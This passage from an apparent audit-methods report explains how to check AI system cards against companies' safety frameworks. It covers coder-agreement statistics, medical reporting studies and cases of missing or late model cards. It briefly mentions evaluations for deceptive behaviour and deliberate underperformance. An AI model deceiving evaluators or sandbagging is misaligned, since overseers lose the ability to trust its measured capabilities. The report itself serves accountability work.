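The study is an imperfect measure of specificity. Its scores also depend on which subjects a framework covers, so a company can lose points for leaving out a topic even if its existing promises are precise. The scores involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. The researchers left out system cards, partly because these vary so much in detail, so the study doesn't measure whether companies kept their promises. An adherence audit measures that instead,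 so the two complement each other.

An auditor can also calculate a simpler measure, specificity, from the coding scheme. Specificity is the share of a framework's commitments that produce a checkable item, which needs a firm verb, a trigger that outsiders can judge and evidence that they can see.

| | Commitments | Checkable | Satisfied | Specificity | Adherence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40 | 30 | 21 | 75% | 70% |
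| Company B | 40 | 8 | 8 | 20% | 100% |

On adherence alone, Company B looks perfect. The full row shows that it made eight promises anyone could check, while Company A kept 21.

Multiplying the two percentages into one score would again hide whether a company had promised little or broken its word. A company could also game its specificity by deleting vague commitments. If Company B deleted 30 of them, its specificity would rise from 20% to 80% without any new promises. The auditor should therefore publish the counts as well as the percentages. It should also publish a score against an outside list of topics, such as SaferAI's, because a company can't raise that score by deleting sentences.

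## Do independent coders reach the same result?

An auditor can publish a codebook in advance and still apply it in a way that other coders would not. The usual test is to have a second person code the same system card without seeing the first person's codes. If the two often disagree, the adherence rate depends on who did the coding, and the company has good reason to dispute the rate.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether independent coders agree when they check system cards against the companies' own frameworks. The closest evidence is from the White House study, whose two coders disagreed on about a quarter of the scores. Most of the other evidence comes from medicine, where some pairs of coders agreed almost perfectly and others agreed much less.

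### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items to which both coders gave the same code. It can be misleading when one code is very common. If two coders never open the card and each mark a random 90% of the items "reported", they will still agree on about 82% of the items.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If there are only two codes, and the coders mark shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the items "reported", then

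$$p_e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. Two people who coded a system card without reading it would get about 0.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if someone pooled all the codes and paired them at random. For two coders and two codes, alpha is usually very close to kappa. *K-Alpha Calculator* explains that alpha also works with any number of coders and can treat some disagreements as larger than others. An auditor could count "reported" against "partly reported" as a smaller disagreement than "reported" against "not found". Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, recommends Cohen's kappa only when the same two coders code every item, and alpha when some codes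 are missing or the number of coders varies.

The statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa with a different chance term. For two codes it is

$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the average share of items that the two coders marked "reported". Gwet objected that kappa's chance term can be anywhere from 0 to 1, when it shouldn't exceed 0.5 (*A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*). AC1's chance term reaches 0.5 when the codes are evenly split and shrinks as one of them becomes more common.

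### Two cards with 87% agreement

Suppose two coders check 100 items in each of two system cards, using only the codes "reported" and "not reported". They agree on 87 items in each card.

| | Card A | Card B |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders: reported | 83 | 44 |
| Both coders: not reported | 4 | 43 |
| Reported according to the first coder only | 7 | 7 |
| Reported according to the second coder only | 6 | 6 |
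| Raw agreement | 87% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

On Card A, the coders mark 90 and 89 items "reported", so the agreement expected by chance is 0.90 × 0.89 + 0.10 × 0.11 = 0.812. Their observed agreement is 0.87, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812) = 0.31. On Card B, they mark 51 and 50 items "reported", so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.74.

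AC1's chance term for Card A is only 2 × 0.895 × 0.105, or 0.188, which gives a coefficient of 0.84. For Card B the term is 0.50, the same as kappa's, so the two coefficients are equal.

The low kappa for Card A is an example of what statisticians call the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that the paradox tends to appear when one code accounts for more than about 60% of cases, and recommends AC1 instead. But AC1 alone would be a poor choice for auditing system cards, because the main purpose of the audit is to find omissions. At least one coder marked 17 of Card A's items "not reported", but both did so for only four of them, so the low kappa is a fair warning. For Card B, both did so for 43 of 56. AC1 can also be high when coders are careless, and would be about 0.78 for the two people who never opened the card.

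The coders' adherence rates for Card A are still almost identical, at 90% and 89%. An auditor could publish the rate with some confidence, but not the list of missing items, which a company is more likely to care about.

The auditor should publish the four counts in the table, since anyone can calculate all the coefficients from them. If there are more than two codes, the auditor should instead publish a grid showing how often each pair of codes occurred. The auditor can also report raw agreement, kappa or alpha, and AC1, with confidence intervals. Even with 100 items, the 95% interval for Card A's kappa is wide, running from about 0.02 to 0.59.

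The most common verbal labels for kappa, from Landis and Koch, are "fair" for 0.21 to 0.40, "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60, "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80 and "almost perfect" for anything higher. Landis and Koch acknowledged that these bands were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. The labels also don't apply to AC1, because its values aren't comparable with kappa's (*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*). Krippendorff is stricter, requiring an alpha of at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. Caban proposes 0.80 for any scoring that decides questions of compliance, which is a sensible target for an audit that might accuse a company of breaking its commitments.

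### How well trial researchers agree

Card A closely resembles a real case. Huang, Traore and colleagues (2018), in *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials in otolaryngology*, checked 182 trials in ear, nose and throat medicine against CONSORT. The two coders trained on five trials and then on ten more, comparing their scores with those of a senior reviewer and an epidemiologist. Their raw agreement was 87% and their kappa 0.32. Huang and colleagues still describe the variability between coders as "quasi-null". The two coders then divided the remaining trials between them, so each of those trials had only one reader and nobody could detect further disagreements.

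The two agreement figures are also hard to reconcile with the study's main result. Together they imply that the coders gave one code to almost 90% of the items, but the average trial reported only 59% of them. At that rate, 87% agreement would normally give a kappa of about 0.73. Huang and colleagues may have averaged kappa across items, or the jointly coded trials may have been unusual. Readers would need the underlying counts to tell which explanation is right.

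Agreement was far higher in *Completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials* (Wilson, Burnett and colleagues, 2018), a study of stroke trials. Two reviewers independently coded all 177 trials, and kappa for individual items ranged from 0.96 to 1.00. The task was easier because the study used only ten CONSORT items and reworded some so that partial reporting had a definite score. For allocation concealment, a trial earned the point only if its report described both how the investigators assigned patients and how they hid the next assignment. A third reviewer helped settle disagreements.

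*Reporting quality of surgical randomised controlled trials in head and neck cancer* (Canagarajah, Porter and colleagues, 2021) shows that agreement can rise as coders revise their rules. Two coders scored three papers and agreed on 65.8% of the codes. They then wrote a scoring guide, tried it on another paper and reached 73.0%. After more discussion and another revision, they reached 92.0% on ten papers.

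The first improvement may be mostly luck, since the 73.0% could come from a single paper on which the coders matched on 27 of the checklist's 37 parts. The second is too large to attribute to luck so easily. But Canagarajah and colleagues didn't report a chance-corrected figure, so it's unclear how much better the coders became at spotting omissions.

Coders who train together can also learn to agree on an odd interpretation. Canagarajah and colleagues found that only 19.5% of trials reported the eligibility criteria for patients, while Huang and colleagues found 92.3% in an overlapping field. The results probably differ because Canagarajah's team also required a full account of how investigators recruited patients. Their coders could agree perfectly under that rule and still get a very different result from a team that didn't use it. Two auditors of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex card could likewise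 talk each other into being certain about whether the misalignment safeguards applied. Pilot rounds expose ambiguous items well, but the auditors then need to publish the rule they chose and their reasons.

Pilots work best on documents outside the study. In *Quality of Reporting of Randomized Clinical Trials in Tai Chi Interventions*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2011) first split CONSORT's compound items to make 40 yes-or-no questions. They scored five older trials together, then three more separately, and discussed the differences. One person coded the 31 trials in the study, and a second checked ten chosen at random. Kappa was at least 0.8 for 95% of the items. Agreement was lowest on the two items about where the investigators had collected the data and who had assigned participants to groups.

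With ten trials, though, a single disagreement can greatly lower kappa. If the coders agree that five trials reported an item and four didn't, and split on the last, kappa is 0.8. If they agree that nine reported it and split on the last, kappa is 0. Most audits will cover only a few system cards, so kappa for a single item will often be almost meaningless without the counts.

Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, offer a good recent model for writing the items. They searched the reporting guideline for every phrase such as "should specify" and turned each requirement into a closed question. For the item on the AI system's version, for example, coders answered questions such as whether the trial gave the version and whether the version had changed during the trial. An item counted as "reported" only if the answer to every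 applicable question was yes. Two reviewers coded everything and a third resolved disagreements. The two reviewers' overall kappa was 0.81, and the paper also gives agreement for each item.

### Language models as coders

Large-scale coding by language models, like that of Srinivasan and colleagues, is useful for spotting broad patterns. Accusing a company of a specific omission requires much more accuracy, and the published tests are not encouraging.

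*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed of these tests. Pairs of human experts coded 150 trials on 37 items as compliant, non-compliant or not applicable, and a senior expert settled disagreements. Sixteen models then coded the same trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the best, matched the experts on 80.6% of items, but marking every item compliant would have matched them on 69.7%. No model's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, exceeded 0.28.

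The models were good at recognising information that was present but bad at noticing omissions. He and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real omissions a model finds with the share of its reported omissions that are real. The best F1 for omissions was 0.385, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.887 for compliant items.

The test by He and colleagues may have exaggerated this weakness, because it asked each model to list only the non-compliant and inapplicable items, so any item that a model forgot to consider counted as compliant. Srinivasan and colleagues asked about one item at a time, and GPT-4o had an average F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.521 in the test by He and colleagues. The two tests used different trials and codes, but the gap is large enough to suggest that how the models are asked affects their scores. The kappa that He and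 colleagues reported also seems too low. With so many compliant items, 80.6% accuracy should give a kappa of at least 0.36 if both figures come from the same pooled codes.

The two teams disagreed about what counts as a mistake. When an article didn't mention any change to the trial's methods, the experts in He's study marked the item non-compliant and treated "not applicable" as the models' most common systematic error, but Srinivasan's reviewers faulted their model for calling such items unreported. A better model can't fix this, because the codebook has to define which answer is right.

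Human judgement also limits what these comparisons can show. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared six older models with two sets of human codes for the same 41 trials. The best model matched one set on 86.5% of items and the other on 81.6%, while the two human sets agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.65. In Srinivasan's study, human reviewers had a kappa of 0.64 on ten articles that two of them checked. These reviewers were judging answers and explanations that the model had already written, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

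The choice of model can change an adherence rate by 26 percentage points. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, gave three models the same 20 trials, prompt and 37 items. Average adherence was 80.8% with ChatGPT-4o, 64.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kappa between pairs of models, with partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. The ratings agreed almost completely on whether a trial explained its background and differed most on whether it explained why it had ended, an item that often doesn't apply. No humans coded these trials, so the study can't show which model was most accurate.

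Newer models have done better overall, with some exceptions. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) compared ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with human reviewers and the original authors on 17 observational studies in rheumatology. Overall agreement was 85.0%, with an AC1 of 0.826. The models matched every human reviewer on standard formatting items, but on whether a study had dealt properly with patients who dropped out, AC1 between Gemini 3 Pro and the senior reviewer was −0.252, worse than chance.

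Models can also be too lenient. In *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (2026), a model scored three reports on a checklist and gave them an average of 96%, while human reviewers gave them 82%. The model counted code "available upon request" as available, but the humans required a public repository. If a company offered to share its biological test results with qualified researchers, a model that lenient might count the results as published.

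Running a model several times shows whether it is consistent, which is much easier to achieve than accuracy. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* tested GPT-4o on 20 abstracts of surgical trials. On measures where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.91 among the model's repeated runs and 0.94 between two human experts. Agreement between the model's average scores and the humans' average was 0.71.

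Caban found a similar pattern in a survey of 55 papers about AI evaluation, coded by Caban and three models from different companies. Their alpha was 0.83 on the question of which agreement statistic, if any, a paper reported, but ranged from 0.37 to 0.54 on three questions that required interpretation. The models had to quote a sentence to support each code, and a program couldn't find 8–10% of those quotations in the papers. Auditors should therefore check every quotation automatically and have a person read the ones that support an accusation.

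Most of the models in these studies are much weaker than the best available in late 2026, so their scores are a poor basis for predicting how a new model would perform. An auditor can measure a new model's performance by testing it on system cards that people have already coded.

### How consistently can models code safety frameworks?

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the closest evidence on safety frameworks themselves. It examines how companies revise their frameworks. The coding covered whether a change to a commitment was material, meaning that it altered what the commitment required, and whether the company's own account of the revision announced the change, partly announced it or left it out.

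A Claude model helped with the first pass of coding 710 commitments, and Zhu adjudicated the codes. Zhu then had the same model repeat the whole exercise three times and two other Claude models code a sample of 50 commitments. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

| | Was the change material? | Was it announced? |
|---|---|---|
| Three repeat runs, with one another | 0.92–0.94 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Two second coders, each with Zhu's codes | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.59 and 0.60 |
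| The two second coders, with each other | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The codebook evidently defined a material change clearly enough for models. Coding announcements was harder, and agreement for both second coders fell below Krippendorff's floor of 0.667. That comparison covers only 33 changes, so the 95% intervals are wide (0.30 to 0.82 and 0.34 to 0.81). Most disagreements were about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. Raw agreement was 94% on the simpler question of whether the company's account pointed to the change at all.

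The second coders, both models, agreed with each other more than with Zhu. They may have applied the codebook more faithfully than Zhu did, or they may interpret text similarly because they come from the same company. Another human coder could have helped settle this, but no human coded independently of Zhu, who calls the lack of one the study's most consequential limitation. Zhu also wrote the codebook and did the adjudication.

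Agreement between the repeat runs and Zhu's announcement codes was at first about 0.7 (alpha). Zhu re-examined every row on which a run had disagreed, had fresh copies of the model code those rows blind, and revised 125 announcement codes in all. Alpha then rose to about 0.85. The re-examination probably corrected real mistakes, but the higher alpha isn't independent evidence, because the runs' disagreements determined which codes Zhu reconsidered.

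The blind coding also produced an example of the kappa paradox. The fresh copies agreed with Zhu on 93% of the materiality codes, but alpha was only 0.43 because 93% of the changes in that group were material.

Zhu's overall result was less sensitive to the choice of coder. In the shared sample, 58% of changes counted as not fully announced under Zhu's codes, compared with 52% and 55% under the second coders' codes. As with Card A, coders can disagree about many individual items and still reach similar totals.

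### A procedure for system cards

An audit should start with a pilot on older system cards that it won't cover. Two people code a card separately, compare their answers and rewrite the items they disagreed on. They then test the new wording on a different card, since they may agree on the first one only because they remember the discussion. At least one of them should not have helped write the codebook. Once they agree on a new card, the auditor dates the codebook and stops changing it.

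The codebook also has to specify where coders should look. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in AI model documentation, including 52 for material about evaluation. A coder who reads only the section called "Evaluations" could easily miss a result, so coders should search the whole card and any document it names.

Both people should then code every item in every card, recording a passage for each "reported" and the search terms they tried for each "not found". A framework might produce 40 items, so ten cards would need only 400 codes from each person. Many trial researchers have two people code a sample and one person code the rest, which makes sense for hundreds of articles but saves little work here.

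A language model can act as a third coder if the auditor asks about one item at a time and checks its quotations. The model should come from a company whose cards aren't being audited. He et al. suggest letting a model clear the well-reported items so that experts can concentrate on the difficult ones. That would be risky in an audit, because the models they tested often marked missing information as compliant. It is safer to use the model to find passages that both human coders missed.

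The auditor calculates agreement before the coders discuss their answers, then publishes the counts for each item. The auditor can calculate kappa or alpha across groups of similar items, such as promises about testing or safeguards, because both statistics can swing widely when there are only a few cards. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends deciding in advance what level of agreement will trigger further human review, and gives a kappa below 0.4 as an example. An auditor could adopt that rule, then exclude any group that still falls short after that review from the adherence rate and list it separately.

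A third person adjudicates the disagreements, without knowing who gave which code, and writes down a reason for each decision. If both readings of a commitment are reasonable, the final code should be "undecidable", even if the adjudicator prefers one. The company can then comment on the draft codes before the auditor finishes, as in the STREAM comparison. The auditor should report how many codes changed at each stage.

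Finally, the auditor releases the coding sheets, which include both coders' original codes, the final codes, the supporting passages, the adjudicator's reasons and the version of each card. If the sheets contained only the final codes, readers could not tell which findings the coders agreed on and which a single adjudicator decided.

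## Does a missing result mean a missing evaluation?

Two coders can agree that a promised result is missing from a system card without knowing why. Suppose a company promised to test whether each new model helps with biological weapons and to publish the result, but the latest card doesn't mention it. The company may never have run the test. It may have run it and left out the result, through carelessness or because it disliked the score. The result may be in a technical report, or the company may have decided that its tests of an earlier model covered the new one. It may also have withheld the result as too sensitive without saying so, which the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers sometimes allow.

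A company that never ran the test, and had no earlier result to rely on, broke its promise to evaluate. If it ran the test or had an earlier result to rely on, it may have broken a promise to report, or no promise at all. Two medical studies from 2004 looked at how often something left out of a published report was also left out of the work, and their results seem at first to conflict.

### Trials that were better than their papers

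*Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials* (Soares, Daniels and colleagues, 2004) examined the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, a publicly funded network that runs cancer trials in the United States and Canada. The group had ended 59 late-stage trials since its founding in 1968. The study excluded three unpublished trials and compared the protocols of the other 56 with the 58 resulting papers. The group's own statistical office then checked the data and could add steps that neither the protocols nor the papers mentioned.

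The papers made the trials look much worse than they were. Every trial had adequate allocation concealment, because the group assigned patients centrally, but only 24 papers mentioned the concealment. In 44 trials, investigators had calculated in advance how many patients they needed, but only nine papers reported this.

We can use the study's counts to calculate how often a step missing from the paper was also missing from the trial. The last column assumes that no paper reported a step the investigators hadn't taken.

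| | Papers reporting it (of 58) | Actually done | Papers omitting it | Omitted and not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 24 | 58 | 34 | 0 (0%) |
| Sample size calculation | 9 | 44 | 49 | 14 (29%) |
| Intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps patients in their original group even if they stop treatment | 40 | 48 | 18 | 10 (56%) |
| Account of patients who dropped out | 53 | 53 | 5 | 5 (100%) |

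An omission from the paper therefore revealed nothing about allocation concealment and almost everything about dropouts. The difference depends on two quantities. If $d$ is the share of trials that took a step, and $r$ is the share of those trials that reported it, then

$$P(\text{not done} \mid \text{not reported}) = \frac{1-d}{(1-d) + d(1-r)}$$

Suppose two AI companies each run 90% of the tests they promise. If one reports only 20% of the tests it runs, there is a 12% chance that a promised test missing from its system card was never run. If the other reports 95%, the chance is 69%. A missing result is therefore stronger evidence of a skipped test when the card is detailed. But nobody outside the companies knows what share of promised tests they run or what share of those they report, so an auditor can't calculate this probability, let alone conclude that a test was skipped.

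The cancer trials were also unusually well run. Several committees and the National Cancer Institute reviewed each protocol, and Soares and colleagues warn that the sample may not be representative. Two of the seven authors worked in the group's statistical unit, so the group was partly assessing its own trials. Soares and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 63 breast cancer trials, which used information from the lead investigators and concluded that poor reporting did reflect poor methods.

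Still, the study is a good reason to look further before drawing conclusions. Soares and colleagues found nine sample size calculations in the papers, 40 once they added the protocols, and 44 after the group's check. For intention-to-treat analysis, the group's check raised the count from 40 to 48. An auditor of system cards should likewise search the other documents first, then ask the company about whatever is still missing.

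### Investigators who denied that anything was missing

Asking works less well when the question is vague. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, by Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, also compared protocols with papers, but looked for missing results. It started from 274 randomised trials that ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg approved in 1994 and 1995. By May 2003, 102 had produced a journal article. Their protocols and articles together contained 3,736 outcomes, the measurements that investigators meant to compare between groups of patients.

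An outcome counted as unreported if the protocol or an article's methods section named it but no article gave any result for it. Of the trials that measured a treatment's benefits, 71% had at least one unreported benefit outcome. Of those that measured harms, 60% had at least one unreported harm outcome. Among the 82 trials with a defined main outcome, 62% changed, introduced or dropped at least one between protocol and article.

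The researchers then asked the investigators whether their trials had any unreported outcomes. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, although the documents clearly showed otherwise in all 42 cases. Next, the researchers sent each investigator a list of the outcomes they had identified as missing. Nobody added to the list. For the 78 trials with unreported outcomes, only 24 investigators gave reasons. The most common were that the result wasn't statistically significant, that it lacked clinical importance, and that the journal had limited space.

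The denials may have been honest, since an investigator could easily forget a minor measurement from years earlier. The pattern of omissions also doesn't quite fit deliberate concealment. Compared with non-significant results, statistically significant ones had 2.4 times the odds of being fully reported for benefits and 4.7 times for harms, though the second estimate is very imprecise (1.8 to 12.0). A significant difference in harms is often bad news for a treatment, so investigators seem to have left out dull results at least as readily as embarrassing ones. *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed*, which also surveyed authors, found a similar link between omission and non-significant results, and similar reasons for leaving results out.

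An AI company might likewise leave a test out of its system card because the model failed it completely and nobody thought the result worth including. The company would also have an obvious motive to omit an alarming score, and outsiders couldn't tell the two omissions apart.

The two studies are compatible because the cancer group's statisticians had the records and checked specific facts about methods, while the Danish investigators answered a broad question about their own omissions. The lesson for an auditor is to ask about named tests, and to publish "nothing is missing" as a statement without treating it as evidence.

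### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Sometimes the whole system card is missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without any information about safety testing, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. This appeared to break two promises described in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). At the White House in 2023, Google agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, on major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. In Seoul in 2024, it promised transparency about its risk assessments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

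Google gave two explanations. On 2 April a spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, according to PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said that the company hadn't published a card because it considered the release "experimental". The explanations are somewhat inconsistent, since the first implies that the report was on its way and the second suggests that it wasn't yet due. Neither cited the exception in the Seoul commitments, so an auditor would have had no grounds for coding the results as withheld.

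Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. The card said that Google would report dangerous capability evaluations separately and that one such report was "coming soon". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager". That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

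Google later published a fuller card. A Future of Life Institute table comparing safety testing at eight companies lists the card's results for weapons, cyber, automated research and deceptive behaviour. The model had crossed Google's early-warning threshold in one cyber category, a result readers would have wanted at launch. But the later card doesn't show which of these tests Google had finished by 25 March, and it may describe a later version of the model.

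xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, also with no card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that xAI hadn't joined the White House commitments but had signed the Seoul ones. The company didn't respond to Nolan's questions about whether a card existed. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, denied that it had done no testing, and said it had run "dangerous capability evals", without giving results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, wondered publicly which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

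The file containing the Grok 4 card is dated 20 August. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI reported results for biology, chemistry, cyber and deception, but didn't classify the model under a safety framework. The card makes Hendrycks's statement more credible, and a claim in July that xAI did no testing would probably have been wrong. But because the card appeared more than a month after the release, it is weak evidence of what xAI knew when it released the model.

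### Deep Think and the earlier model's tests

The February 2026 upgrade to Deep Think is a different case, because Google had published a safety assessment of a related model. Google first told the Midas Project that Gemini 3 Pro's evaluations covered the upgrade. When asked again, it said it had "conducted additional safety evaluations", as Model Republic reports. That left open whether the old results covered the new version, and Google had still not shown the Midas Project where to read the new ones.

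The evidence for the first answer is mixed. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting of that model, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) provides an assessment of the model. But Google gave the previous generation of Deep Think its own card, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), and called the new version a "major upgrade" in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Google (2026) also published a note on how it measured the upgrade's capabilities, so it evidently thought the old benchmark scores needed replacing.

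Google released the Deep Think upgrade on 12 February and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own card, a week later. Model Republic infers that the upgraded Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would mean Google's first answer was wrong. The timing suggests this but doesn't prove it. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's dated list, has no Deep Think card between those for Gemini 3 Pro in November and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

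An auditor can fairly code the new evaluations as "not found" and print both replies beside the code. Accusing Google of skipping the evaluations would be unfair. The missing results also don't by themselves show a breach of Google's framework, which doesn't commit the company to publishing results for each model.

### Later cases in 2026

SpaceXAI, the company formed when SpaceX bought xAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 9 July 2026 without a model card, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. The company doesn't seem to have explained why. It has since published a card, whose stated primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. By contrast, xAI's earlier *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, opens with the model's safety profile and covers weapons, cyber and manipulation under the company's framework.

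The trade site Forkast then complained of the "continued absence of a formal model card" for the next model, apparently Grok 4.6. But SpaceXAI has also published a Grok 4.6 card. Without a record of where and when the reporter looked, a reader can't tell whether the card came out after the article or the reporter missed it.

It is harder to say whether Google reported late on its most recent flagship, Gemini 4 Argon. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google was withholding the model from the public and giving it only to a limited group. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's safety approach on 13 October, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated the same month. The report has sections on weapons risks, outside testing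 and whether the model deliberately underperformed. If Google published nothing with the limited release, an auditor could call the report late or on time, depending on which release they measure from.

### Rules for coding silence

The safest wording for a missing result is "not found" rather than "not done". The Future of Life Institute's table similarly lists automated research as "Not Mentioned" for five of the eight companies. If a company admits that it skipped a test, the auditor can quote the admission.

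"Not found" means little unless the auditor lists the places searched. Chan and colleagues named the three databases they used and also contacted the investigators. For a system card, the list should include the card itself, any earlier card it refers to, framework reports, technical reports, research papers and the company's safety pages. Google DeepMind, for example, directs readers to its safety reports for full results and to its model cards for summaries. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a separate research paper gave the details of the tests for deceptive behaviour. The auditor should save a dated copy of each page, because companies can add a document later without making the date of the addition clear.

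Coders also need to be careful with references to other documents. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the model's testing as "largely similar" to the testing in the Grok 4 card. A coder can use the Grok 4 card to learn how a test works, but "largely" doesn't specify which tests changed, and the Grok 4 scores are not results for Grok 4.1.

The search also needs a cut-off date. One sensible choice is to code twice, on the day of release to check whether users had the information when they needed it, and again 30 days later to allow for a short delay.

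| Release | First available | Card at launch? | Card after 30 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | No | Yes, with dangerous capability results to follow |
| Grok 4 | By 17 July 2025 | No | No; the file is dated 20 August |
| Deep Think upgrade | 12 February 2026 | None of its own | Only the Gemini 3.1 Pro card |
| Grok 4.5 | 9 July 2026 | No | Unclear, because the card's publication date is uncertain |

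The codebook must also define the release. The first day customers or the public could use the model is a better starting point than the company's label, because a company could otherwise postpone its reporting indefinitely by calling a widely available model "experimental". For a restricted launch such as Argon's, the auditor can record both dates.

Before publishing, the auditor should send the company every item coded "not found". The Danish study suggests asking, for each item, whether the company ran the test on this model, when it finished the test, and where the result is. If the company relied on an earlier model, it should name the model and explain why the result still applies. The list has to be thorough, because the company may well not mention anything the auditor missed.

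The auditor then publishes the company's reply next to the original code, or notes there that none came. The code should change only if the company points to a public document that was available by the cut-off date. A statement like Hendrycks's, that the tests took place, belongs in the notes because it may be true but doesn't include any results.

An audit needs to count missing documents separately from items missing within published documents. Chan and colleagues excluded the 172 trials with no published article before counting missing outcomes in the other 102. Many of the 172 may never have started or finished, so treating all their outcomes as unreported would have been misleading.

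Suppose a company releases three models, each with ten applicable items. Two of the models have cards that satisfy nine items each, and the third has no card. Counting the missing card as ten failures gives an adherence rate of 60% (18 of 30), which makes the two published cards look worse than they are. Leaving it out gives 90% (18 of 20), which rewards the company for publishing nothing about the third model. The auditor should report that two of the three releases had a card, and that those cards satisfied 90% of their items.

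This distinction also matters for OpenAI's Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control. OpenAI did publish a system card for Astra, so the allegation concerns missing items, which an auditor has to check one at a time.

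## Which version of a framework should a system card be held to?

Companies revise their frameworks often, so an auditor has to choose which version to check a system card against. On 30 June 2026, according to Zhu, xAI replaced its numerical limit on lying in the MASK test with a general statement about acceptable risk. Nine days later the company launched Grok 4.5. An auditor who uses the June text has no numerical limit to compare the model's score with.

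Suppose a framework contains 20 commitments that apply to a company's next model. Shortly before the release, the company deletes four of them and loosens two others. Its system card then satisfies all 16 remaining commitments, an adherence rate of 100%. Under the earlier text, the same card satisfies only 14 of 20, or 70%. Both rates are correct, but a reader who sees only the 100% won't learn that the company deleted or loosened six commitments before the release.

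### How COMPare checked trials against their original plans

Medical investigators can create the same problem by changing a trial's outcomes after it begins. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in five leading medical journals (the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*). CONSORT listed all five as endorsing its guidelines.

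For each of the 67 trials, the team looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, or a later one with a change log that showed the original outcomes. If it found neither, it used the last registry entry from before the start date. One researcher then searched the article and its appendices for every planned outcome, a second checked the work, and a senior academic checked it again. Assessing each trial took one to seven hours.

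| | Result across the 67 trials |
|---|---|
| Planned main outcomes reported as main outcomes | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| Planned secondary outcomes reported as secondary outcomes | 450 of 818 (55%) |
| New outcomes added without notice | 365, or 5.4 per trial |
| New outcomes that the article declared as new | 14% |
| Trials with at least one discrepancy | 58 (87%) |

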